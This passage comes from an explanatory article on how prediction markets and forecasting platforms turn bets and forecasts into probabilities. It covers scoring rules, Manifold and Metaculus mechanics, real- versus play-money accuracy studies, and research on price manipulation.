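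Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that all traders bet everything they have. A more cautious trader bets more the further their belief is from the price. They considered traders with log utility, for whom a doubling of wealth is worth the same whether they are rich or poor. At price *p*, such a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] YES shares, where a negative number means buying NO. Because this amount rises linearly with belief, the price at which YES and NO purchases balance is the average belief, weighted by wealth.

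Suppose traders with $900 between them believe an event is 30% likely, and a trader with $100 believes it is 90% likely. The average belief weighted by money is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%. The market clears at 36 cents, where the optimist wants to buy 234 YES shares for about $84 and the pessimists want to buy 234 NO shares for about $150. A simple average of the two beliefs would be 60%. In Manski's model the price would be 30 cents, because at that price the pessimists are indifferent between YES and NO, and the optimist's $100 is too little to push it higher.

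Weighting by wealth can help accuracy if past winners are better forecasters. If the event happens, the optimist's $100 grows to $250, and a similar question would be priced at 45% if both traders' beliefs stayed the same. If it doesn't happen, the optimist is left with about $16, and the next price would be 31%. This only works if people's wealth comes from forecasting. Someone who made a fortune in cryptocurrency has as much weight on a question about AI legislation as someone who made the same amount by forecasting.

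With other attitudes to risk, the price and the average belief differ, though usually only slightly. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated the average belief under several assumptions about risk and the distribution of beliefs, and every combination put it between 54% and 59%. They called Manski's model the worst case.

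These models give the least reason to treat a price as the traders' average belief when the price is near 0 or 1 and when beliefs differ widely, and many AGI contracts fit both descriptions. Unless traders are very cautious, prices tend to be too close to 50%, so unlikely events look likelier than the average trader thinks. Very cautious traders push prices too far towards 0 or 1. The models also leave out the cost of waiting years for a payout.

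*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", since what matters is whether the price predicts the event, and Manski had not offered a method that predicts better. That is a fair point, because an average belief isn't necessarily the best forecast. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, which would be right if they had all found the same evidence, but someone with all three pieces should be at about 93%. Traders could in principle get closer to 93% by inferring something from each other's purchases.

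### Order books and automated market makers

On Polymarket and Kalshi, which use order books, how far a trade moves the price depends on the offers already waiting. Suppose people are offering 200 YES shares at 32 cents, 300 at 35 cents and 500 at 40 cents. Someone who buys 600 shares takes all of the first two offers and 100 shares from the third. The buyer pays an average of 34.8 cents per share, and the cheapest remaining offer is 40 cents. If 2,000 shares had been on offer at 32 cents, the same purchase would not have moved the price.

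Professional market makers supply many of these offers. In an example from the forum explainer *Designing Prediction Markets*, a market maker buys YES at 60 cents, sells it at 65 cents and keeps the 5-cent difference whenever both trades happen. Market makers risk trading with someone who knows something they don't. If they worry about this, they can widen the gap between the two prices or make no offers.

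An obscure question may attract no offers. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call this the thin market problem, in which a person with useful information may find nobody to trade with, so the information never reaches the price. If the best bid is 5 cents and the lowest offer is 60 cents, the midpoint of 32.5% may not be anyone's forecast.

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed *market scoring rules* to address thin markets and the irrationality of trading against people who may know more. A sponsor posts an opening probability, which anyone may replace with their own. Each trader receives the score earned by their probability and pays the score earned by the one they replaced. The scoring rule is proper, so a trader who intends to trade once expects to do best by entering their true belief.

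The usual market scoring rule multiplies the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome by a constant, *b*. With *b* = 100, a trader who moves the probability of an event from 50% to 80% gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 if the event happens, and loses 91.6 if it doesn't, because 100 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6.

Most sites present the same arrangement as a shop that sells shares. The total that traders have paid depends on the number of YES shares (*q*₁) and NO shares (*q*₂) they hold:

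C = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase increases C. The current price of YES is e^(*q*₁/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets. At the start, both quantities are zero, so the price is 50% and C is 100 × ln 2 = 69.3. For the price to reach 80%, e^(*q*₁/*b*) must be four times e^(*q*₂/*b*), so the trader must buy 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 YES shares. C is then 100 × ln 5 = 160.9, so the trader pays 91.6, or about 66 cents a share. If the event happens, the shares pay 138.6 and the profit is 47.0, as before.

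If a second trader then moves the price from 80% down to 60% and the event happens, the second trader loses 28.8, the first still gains 47.0, and the sponsor pays the difference of 18.2. The sponsor would have paid the same amount to a single trader who moved the price from 50% to 60%. Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the sponsor's cost always depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many trades come in between. The sponsor pays the most when the price reaches certainty and turns out to be right. Starting from 50%, that costs *b* ln 2, or 69.3.

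A sponsor who already has an opinion can reduce the expected cost by opening the market at their own estimate. If the sponsor thinks the chance is 10%, opening at 10% cuts the expected cost of paying for complete certainty from 69.3 to 32.5. But if the unlikely event happens, the sponsor could lose 230.

This subsidy replaces the noise traders. A trader who has good reason to believe the probability is 80% can expect to make 19.3 by correcting a price of 50%, even if nobody else trades. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* therefore treats *b* as a measure of how important a question is. If researching the question takes $50 worth of work, *b* has to be at least 260 for the trade to cover that cost, and the sponsor could then lose up to $180.

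Choosing *b* is also awkward because it determines how far a given amount of money moves the price, and Chen and Pennock call the choice more art than science. With *b* = 10, $9.16 is enough to move the price from 50% to 80%. With *b* = 1,000, spending $91.60 moves it only from 50% to 54%. They describe a variant in which *b* grows as people buy more shares, so that the price moves easily at first and less easily later. The tradeoff is that the prices of all the outcomes can add up to more than $1.

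The rule also does not guarantee honesty from people who trade more than once. Someone can push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting them. In an order book, a trader who alone knows something makes more money by trading on it gradually than by revealing it all at once.

The logarithmic version also has an advantage when questions are linked. A sponsor who has paid for a market on each of several events can offer bets on every combination of them at no extra cost. People can then bet on whether a company will top a leaderboard *given that* it releases a new model, and those bets leave the probability of the release unchanged. Hanson proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. However, the computing power needed to keep the prices of many combinations consistent can quickly become impractical.

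### Manifold's pools

Manifold uses a different formula. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, its yes/no markets have used a pool of shares inspired by Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, since March 2022. Under the earlier system, a bet's payout could change after someone placed it. Now 100 YES shares always pay Ṁ100 if the answer is yes. The fee for creating a market funds the pool.

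In the simplest case, the number of YES shares in the pool multiplied by the number of NO shares must stay constant. Take a pool with 100 of each, so that the product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader spends Ṁ50 on YES:

1. The Ṁ50 becomes 50 YES shares and 50 NO shares, and the pool now has 150 of each.
2. The trader takes out YES shares until the product is 10,000 again. With 150 NO shares in the pool, 66.7 YES shares can stay, so the trader gets 83.3.
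3. The new price of YES is the NO shares divided by all the shares in the pool: 150 / 216.7 = 69.2%.

The trader has paid an average of 60 cents a share. Manifold gives the two kinds of share different weights in the formula so that a creator can open a market at a probability other than 50%.

Near 50%, this pool behaves almost exactly like Hanson's rule with *b* = 100. Towards the extremes, the pool is much harder to move.

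| Cost of moving the price from 50% to | Logarithmic rule, *b* = 100 | Pool of 100 YES and 100 NO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| 99% | 391.2 | 895.0 |
| Most the sponsor can lose | 69.3 | 100.0 |

A trader who is certain of YES would have to put Ṁ559 into this pool to move the price from 95% to 99%, for a profit of Ṁ13. Many people won't bother, so a small Manifold market can stay at 95% long after the answer has become obvious.

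Both formulas always give a price, which an order book can't do on a question that few people trade. Before the first trade, though, that price is only the number at which someone opened the market, and after one trade it depends on that trader's budget as well as their belief. Someone who thinks an event is 95% likely but has only $20 to spend can move a logarithmic market with *b* = 100 from 50% to 59%. A reader who sees 59% can't tell from the price that the only trader was almost certain. The number of traders and the size of the pool are therefore worth checking before quoting a price from a small market.

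### How Metaculus scores and combines forecasts

Metaculus has no trades, so it needs one formula to reward forecasters and another to combine their forecasts.

The Baseline score rescales the log score so that, on a yes/no question, a 50% forecast earns 0 and a correct forecast of 100% earns 100. Metaculus subtracts the log score of a 50% forecast, divides by ln 2 and multiplies by 100. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if it is right and loses 132 if it is wrong. A forecast of 99% earns 99 or loses 564. A trader who moves the price in one of Hanson's markets from 50% to the same forecast makes the same profit or loss if *b* is about 144. In effect, each Metaculus forecaster has a private subsidised market whose price nobody else can change.

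The Peer score compares a forecaster's log score with the average log score of the others on the same question. Suppose three people say 80%, 60% and 40%, and the event happens. Their Peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero. Forecasters still maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, because they can't change what the others have said. A forecast of 99% on something obvious earns nearly 100 Baseline points, but almost no Peer points if everyone else says 99% too. Metaculus adds up Baseline scores for one leaderboard, which favours people who answer many questions. It averages Peer scores for another, which gives people who research a few questions a better chance.

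If the answer to a continuous question, such as the date of AGI, falls beyond the range on offer, Metaculus scores the question as if it had been a yes/no question about whether that would happen. Only the total probability a forecaster put beyond the limit counts.

Scores are also averaged over time. If someone forecasts 60% for ten days and 90% for the next twenty, and the event happens, the first forecast scores 26 points and the second 85. The second counts twice as much because it stood for twice as long, so the overall score is 65. Metaculus says this is meant to encourage people to keep their forecasts up to date. Markets also reward speed, because the first person to trade on news gets the best price.

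Because tournament scores were averaged over time, a bot could once score well by copying the community's median, without doing any research. Metaculus closed this loophole by hiding the median for a while after a question opens. During that time, a bot with nothing to copy has to forecast something like 50%, and it loses points to anyone who knows more. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which normally count only the forecast in place when it reveals the median.

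The extra weight on recent forecasts can change the community prediction a lot. Suppose five people forecast 20%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 70%, in that order. The ordinary median is 30%. With illustrative weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weighted median is 60%, because the three lowest forecasts have a combined weight of 6, which is less than half the total of 15. After a big model release, the community prediction can therefore move a long way before most forecasters have returned to the question.

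A median also ignores how far away the dissenters are. Suppose the $1,000 in the earlier example belongs to ten people with $100 each, nine of whom believe 30% and one 90%. The log-utility market price is 36%, but the median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the tenth person said 31%. This protects the forecast from eccentric or joke answers, but it also discards whatever a well-informed dissenter knows. The retired Metaculus Prediction was meant to recover some of that information by giving more weight to people with good records. Metaculus also "extremised" it, or pushed it away from 50%. This moves the forecast in the right direction if forecasters have separate evidence, as in the example of the three people at 70%, but makes it overconfident if they have all read the same news story.

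### When prizes reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But a contest that pays only the top few entrants rewards them for maximizing their chance of finishing near the top.

Suppose 100 people enter a contest with one prize for the best score and nothing for anyone else, and all of them believe that each of five unrelated events is 70% likely. If everyone forecasts 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one person instead forecasts 100% for all five, that person's expected Brier score gets worse, but they get a perfect score and win outright if all five events happen, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Log scores create the same incentive, because a forecast of 99% would win in the same cases.

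The temptation to forecast recklessly shrinks as the number of questions grows, because a reckless forecaster is sure to miss some of them. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found this in Probability Football, a free contest in which entrants gave a probability for every American football game of the season and the top three won cash. In 2003, two test entries that copied market prices came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. Wolfers and Zitzewitz then simulated entries that strayed from those prices, and found that a change of only one percentage point gave the best chance of a prize. About 40% of entrants went much further, giving 0% or 100% in at least a tenth of their games, but this group made up only 5% of the top 5% of finishers.

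Metaculus contests are usually much shorter than a football season. Lehmann (2025), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, examined exchange-rate questions from a 2022 Metaculus contest with 64 questions and a prize pool of $2,500. The average payment was less than $10 per forecaster, and only the most accurate forecasters could claim anything. Lehmann notes that the conditions under which proper scoring leads to honest answers don't necessarily hold on Metaculus. With so little money at stake, many forecasters probably reported their true beliefs, but those who cared most about winning had a reason to misreport them.

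AI contests may be especially vulnerable because the outcomes of their questions tend to be correlated. If models improve faster than expected, they will probably beat forecasts on several benchmarks at once, and perhaps on revenue and investment too. Thirty such questions may therefore amount to only a handful of independent ones. An entrant who exaggerates every forecast toward fast progress is in effect making one large bet, which has a much better chance of winning first place than thirty independent bets would.

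## Experiments on real money, play money and reputation

Many economists expect people to forecast better when they can lose money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. TradeSports, an exchange based in Ireland, offered contracts on each game for real money, and NewsFutures offered equivalent contracts for play money. NewsFutures gave new members a free stake, topped up anyone who ran low, and let its richest players bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. A program recorded each game's last price on both sites before noon on game day.

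TradeSports and NewsFutures tied, with a Brier score of 0.219 each. Favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of their games, while favourites on NewsFutures had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8%. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also entered both sets of prices in Probability Football, the contest described earlier, where the average of the human forecasts scored 0.227. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th.

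Football was an easy subject for play money because traders on both sites could read bookmakers' odds and extensive press coverage. The two sites' prices differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, so neither could be much more accurate than the other. Someone who traded on TradeSports whenever NewsFutures disagreed would have made 4.8%, and the reverse strategy would have made 8.0%. The study treats this as a sign that the best estimate lay between the two prices, but over 208 games, profits of that size could easily be luck. Servan-Schreiber was also the chief executive of NewsFutures.

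Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared the same two exchanges on a wider range of events. *Predictive Power of Markets* (Luckner 2008) lists these events as other team sports, tennis, golf, the direction of financial markets, and political questions such as whether John Edwards would be a vice-presidential candidate in 2004. Rosenbloom and Notz found no significant difference in accuracy on team sports. On the other events, TradeSports was slightly but significantly more accurate, even though an average of 201 contracts were traded there, compared with 7,600 on NewsFutures.

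They suggested that bookmakers' odds guide everyone in team sports, while on other subjects people with better information go to real-money markets, where they can profit from it. They also argued that losing traders leave real-money markets when their money runs out, but stay on play-money sites. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, that only good forecasters get rich on a play-money site.

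The real-money advantage came from a narrow set of questions. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano report in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* that part of it came from questions about whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and the rest from a small mixture of tennis, golf, politics and other events. The scarce-information explanation doesn't fit the Dow very well, since anyone can watch the index. Perhaps people with money at stake updated their prices faster.

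Gruca and colleagues looked for the same advantage in box-office forecasts for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. They compared the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets with the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange. The average error was 41% on the Iowa markets and 31% on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). But only people with a university affiliation could trade on the Iowa film markets. In about half of those markets, all the traders were students whom the organisers had given $5 or $10, so the study is a weak test of what happens when people risk their own money.

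They also checked whether play-money prices improve as good forecasters get richer. Across 568 films, the Hollywood exchange's average error was 37% in 1999, 30% in 2000 and 36% in 2002, so there was no lasting improvement. The number of players roughly tripled over about the same period, and the newcomers may have offset any improvement among the veterans.

People chose which of these sites to join, so the sites may have differed in their traders as well as in the kind of money they used. Luckner removed that choice by randomly assigning 60 students to three groups, each with its own play-money markets on the last 20 matches of the 2006 soccer World Cup. Everyone in the first group received €50. In the second, the top three traders won €500, €300 and €200, and the others got nothing. In the third, each student's payment was proportional to their final play-money holdings, and the average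 was again €50.

Luckner expected the third group, whose pay was most like real money, to do best. Its favourite outcome happened in only four matches, compared with seven for the flat-fee group and nine for the contest group. The third group's prices for the three possible results of a match added up to about 53 on average, when they should have added up to 100. Luckner thought that students with something to lose had bid too cautiously, and trading was too thin for anyone to correct the prices. But each pay scheme had only one group, so a few timid or badly informed students could have produced the same result. Luckner's earlier account of the experiment, *Prediction Markets* (2007), also warns that public real-money markets probably attract people who like risk, and might therefore do better.

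### Markets against scored polls

A larger set of experiments tested whether forecasters need a market at all. They were part of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to "prediction polls", in which they stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams of up to 15. Participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Traders competed for a ranking based on play-money earnings, so the experiments did not test the effect of cash.

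In both seasons, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the average, the team polls beat the market, especially in the early stages of long questions. Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10% to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. Superforecasters don't account for the result, because the researchers had moved them into a separate group, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Teamwork may explain some of the advantage, since traders had no teammates to consult.

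In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues measured how much each adjustment contributed. They studied 535 people whom the project had randomly assigned to a market. Each person had to state their own probability before placing any order, so the same people produced both the prices and the poll. The scores below cover 113 yes/no questions and are half the published figures, which use a scale from 0 to 2.

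| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| Same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| Same, pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.105 |

The poll beat the market only when the average was weighted by forecasters' records. A forecaster with half the highest initial weight ended up with a sixteenth of the best forecaster's influence. The final step turned an average of 70% into 84%. Dana and colleagues had chosen these settings using earlier data, so they weren't fitting the method to the answers.

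The fully adjusted beliefs were not significantly more accurate than prices (p = 0.15), but the average of the two was (p = 0.004). Traders' stated beliefs evidently contained information that their trades had not put into the price. Traders had seen the market price before stating their beliefs, so a poll run without a market might be less accurate.

Metaculus' community prediction ignores track records, so it is closer to the second row than the fourth. The retired Metaculus Prediction was closer to the fourth. A new platform has no track records to use, so on this evidence it might do better with a market at first. According to Atanasov's article, about twenty questions per person were enough for useful weights.

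Hanson's *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, summarises a later study from the same project, which covered about 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets using his logarithmic scoring rule were more accurate than order-book markets, mainly when there were few traders, and about as accurate as the elaborately adjusted polls. Choosing the best 2% of forecasters in one year and using only them in later years improved accuracy by about 14% to 18%, and it made no difference whether they were selected for their results in a market or a poll.

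Selection on that scale could easily hide an effect of money. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, compared its professional superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 central bank meetings. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports average Brier scores of 0.102 for the superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket, on the 0-to-2 scale. The superforecasters did better, but they all had proven records, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether cash helps or hurts accuracy.

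### Manifold's cash markets

Manifold came close to testing real money against play money on a single site, a test that comparing different sites could not provide. In September 2024 it launched sweepcash, a second currency that users could redeem for dollars, and offered some questions in both sweepcash and play money. It ended the scheme on 28 March 2025.

In a letter to investors, Manifold gave two main reasons for ending sweepstakes. It had adopted them as a legally tested way around federal restrictions on election and sports markets, but those restrictions had since eased, and Kalshi was better placed to benefit. More importantly, fewer people used sweepcash than the company had hoped. The second currency made the site confusing, and users strongly associated Manifold with play money. After the shutdown, the company's measures of new-user conversion and site activity rose for the first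 time in months.

These reasons concern demand, and the letter doesn't compare the accuracy of prices in the two currencies. Paired prices would be useful evidence because the website and question wording were the same. They still wouldn't isolate the effect of money, since users chose which currency to bet and could look at one price before trading on the other. If most users looked at the other price first, the two prices would stay close even if one group of traders knew much more. Cases where the prices diverged would be the informative ones, and a fair test would have to score both prices at the same moment.

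### Hypermind against Kalshi and Polymarket

The most recent comparison comes from Hypermind, a play-money exchange whose best traders share a few thousand euros a year in prizes. Unlike NewsFutures, it never gives more play money to traders who run out, so poor forecasters lose their influence. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, scored all 1,141 Hypermind markets that resolved cleanly between May 2014 and July 2026. This is the company's own report, published on 27 July, and its author also led the 2004 football study.

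The scores below use prices from halfway through each market's life. For the two real-money exchanges, they cover only markets that had close counterparts on other platforms.

| Exchange | Markets | Brier score | Score with Hypermind's mix of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 1,141 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket | 259 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi | 183 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Hypermind's better score is not directly comparable with its rivals' scores, because the exchanges ran markets on different questions, often in different years. About 70% of Hypermind's markets were on elections and geopolitics, and only 3% were on sports, the topic on which both rivals scored worst. Adjusting for topic removes more than half of the gap between Kalshi and Hypermind. This adjustment is uncertain, because economics gets 21% of the weight and Kalshi's score on that topic comes from only about 13 markets.

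Hypermind's score also benefits because the report splits markets with several possible outcomes into separate yes/no questions, which adds many easy questions about candidates with little chance of winning. Someone who knows nothing and gives six candidates an equal chance scores 0.14, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% on a two-way question. Polymarket and Kalshi split their markets in a similar way, but may not do so as often in this sample.

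Servan-Schreiber reasonably concludes only that the three exchanges are in the same range. Their average calibration errors were also similar, between 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points. The report is therefore evidence against the view that forecasters must risk money to produce good probabilities, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from doing so.

### What money could change

Money can affect a forecast in several ways, and a comparison of two websites can't separate their effects. Most obviously, the prospect of profit can motivate people to put more effort into research, which should matter more for an obscure bill than for a football game. Researchers could measure this by repeating Luckner's experiment with many groups for each pay scheme and recording how long people spend on each question.

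Cash also changes who takes part. Random assignment removes this effect without showing how large it is. To measure it, researchers could let half of their recruits choose between a cash market and a play-money one, and assign the other half at random. If cash helped only among those who had chosen it, its main value would be in attracting the right people.

How much people bet depends on both their confidence and their wealth. Confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy, since Atanasov found that traders often misjudge when to make large bets. An exchange could separate the effects of confidence and wealth by giving everyone the same budget in some markets and randomly varying the maximum bet.

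A hedger, such as a start-up insuring itself against an AI bill, may knowingly pay more than a contract is worth. Comparing traders' orders with their stated beliefs would reveal such purchases, but it would also pick up loss-making orders placed for other reasons. In Dana and colleagues' play-money market, traders placed 16% of orders at prices that implied a loss by their own stated beliefs. The share was 13% for orders that opened new positions and 28% for orders that reversed existing ones, which traders may have done to lock in a profit.

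Some people bet for fun, and theory leaves open whether these noise traders make prices more accurate. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, examined this indirectly in Asterisk (2026) by comparing trading volume with accuracy on Polymarket and Kalshi. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with higher volume were more accurate, but he found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Popular questions may be easier or harder than obscure ones, so an exchange would have to promote or subsidise randomly chosen markets to find out whether extra traders improve accuracy.

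None of these studies separately tests the effect of money on AI questions. Even in Hypermind's large sample, science, technology and health made up only 4% of markets, or about 46, and the report gives no separate score for them. A question about a public leaderboard may be like a football game, with so much public information that cash adds little. A question about an unannounced model release depends on facts that few people have, so cash might help by attracting those people. Cash might be unnecessary for this on Manifold, which told its investors that many of its active users work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

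## Evidence on manipulation and large traders

A lobbyist who wants an AI bill to look doomed can manipulate the price by buying NO shares until the implied chance of passage falls sharply, then send the new price to reporters. The lobbyist may not mind losing the money. Traders can also fake volume by trading with themselves, which makes a market look busier even if its price doesn't move. Or someone can change the event itself, as when an executive announces something because people have bet on it. Most research concerns price manipulation.

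### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that attempts to distort a price can make it more accurate. A manipulator is a kind of noise trader, buying for reasons unrelated to the true odds, and the manipulator's losses pay for other people's research. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and a manipulator buys 1,000 YES shares at 40 cents. On average, the manipulator loses $100 to the sellers. If working out the true chance takes $60 worth of effort, someone now has a reason to do it.

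In one model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. They correct for the push they expect, so the average target doesn't affect the price. Greater uncertainty about the target makes informed trading more profitable, which can raise average accuracy. According to *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, real-money markets that are open to almost anyone should become more accurate as the number of rich manipulators known to be interested in them grows.

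All this depends on somebody collecting the $100. That person has to be watching the market, know enough to see that the price is wrong, and have money to spare. They also need time, because a manipulator who buys an hour before a reporter checks the price may get the desired headline before anyone reacts. And if other traders mistake the purchase for a sign of new information, they may buy too instead of betting against it.

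### Laboratory markets

In an experiment that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006, an asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half knew the second, so their combined information identified the payout. Some traders earned a bonus for pushing up the median price. The rest knew which way these traders would push and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

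In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who watched the market and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators, who earned more when more outsiders guessed a particular value, tried to move the price, but this did not make the outsiders' guesses less accurate.

Manipulators in both experiments had to bear their own trading losses, and each could leave the others to spend money on manipulation. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed those restraints by giving manipulators plenty of money, telling them the asset's true value and paying them only for how much the outsiders invested in the wrong answer. These manipulators did mislead the outsiders, but they mainly distorted completed trades, and the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative. Deck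 and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session per treatment, so the result may partly reflect the particular traders in each session.

Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody is manipulating the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that people playing the role of managers made worse decisions because they ignored useful prices they suspected had been manipulated.

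### Election markets

From 1880 to 1944, New York had a large betting market on elections. Party operatives bet in it openly, and newspapers sometimes accused them of rigging the odds. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found 19 accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, the odds moved about 3.5 percentage points in the expected direction on the day of the alleged manipulation. They were back in their earlier range by the second day, but then began to rise again. Some of the accusations may have been false, and real news could have caused some of the movements.

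A clearer case came on 15 October 2004, when a single trader on TradeSports drove the price of the contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf found no statistically significant effect on the price three minutes after the attack ended. An attack the month before had lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes. The October attack cost about $20,000 and was covered in *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, so it would have been a cheap way to get publicity.

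Rhode and Strumpf also made 11 planned trades of their own on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, using a digit of the Dow Jones index to decide which candidate to back. They spent $3,116, about 2% of the total volume, and traded late in the evening, when few people were watching. Even so, half the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Iowa offered separate contracts on the winner and on the candidates' vote shares. When Rhode and Strumpf bought only one type, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not treat the purchases as news.

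### Random bets on Manifold

Presidential elections attract unusually many traders. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested 817 Manifold markets that averaged 27 traders each. These markets covered a much wider range of subjects, and many were about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each market to one of three treatments: buying YES until the price rose by 5 points, buying NO until it fell by 5 points, or doing nothing.

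These bets opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the YES and NO groups. Other traders narrowed it to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In the markets that were still unresolved at 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points.

Some markets recovered faster than others:

| Feature of the market | Gap after a week if yes | Gap after a week if no |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
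| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| At least the median total volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the usual 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may have recovered faster for some other reason.

Simulations suggest two reasons why a false price can last. First, cautious traders with limited money don't bet enough to correct it fully. With 11 simulated traders whose beliefs were fixed, only about 40% of the price shift disappeared. Second, traders may treat the new price as evidence. When traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, none of the shift disappeared.

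Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with 4-point moves in 110 of Manifold's real-money sweepcash markets. The gap narrowed over six days but did not close. In markets with trades in the previous 24 hours, prices recovered by 43% with sweepcash and 51% with play money, so cash made no obvious difference.

The experiment may understate what a determined manipulator could do, because Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet per market. They also excluded questions that would resolve after 2025, including many about AGI, because very long-running markets are less typical of other platforms. They acknowledged that such markets might be easier to manipulate.

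### Traders who can move a major market

The best-documented case of possible manipulation by a large trader comes from Intrade's 2012 presidential market. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade in that market and found that one account placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks. The account lost $6.9 million in all.

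On election day, the trader posted very large standing offers that kept Romney's price near 30 and Barack Obama's near 70. Obama's price rose on Betfair, the British exchange, but hardly moved on Intrade. The trader spent $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep Intrade's prices at those levels. When he paused at about 9 p.m., Obama's price on Intrade quickly rose to Betfair's level.

Other traders took his money, as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts, but the price stayed wrong for hours. Filling the offers would have taken more than $100,000, and traders had no quick way to send new funds to Intrade. Rothschild and Sethi thought an attempt to help Romney's campaign was more plausible than a sincere bet, because Romney shares were consistently cheaper on Betfair. They couldn't rule out a sincere bet by someone who found Betfair too difficult to use.

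In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket. The buyer was a French trader with several accounts. Polymarket said he was acting on his own view of the election, and he later said he had commissioned polls asking people how they thought their neighbours would vote. He won tens of millions of dollars. One correct bet doesn't prove that his method was good, but he may have been the sort of well-funded, informed trader that Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on. While the bets were coming in, people couldn't have told from the price alone whether he was informed or trying to mislead them.

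A large trader's effect also depends on when they trade. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites research showing that the effect of a purchase of a given size on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market fell more than tenfold as the election approached.

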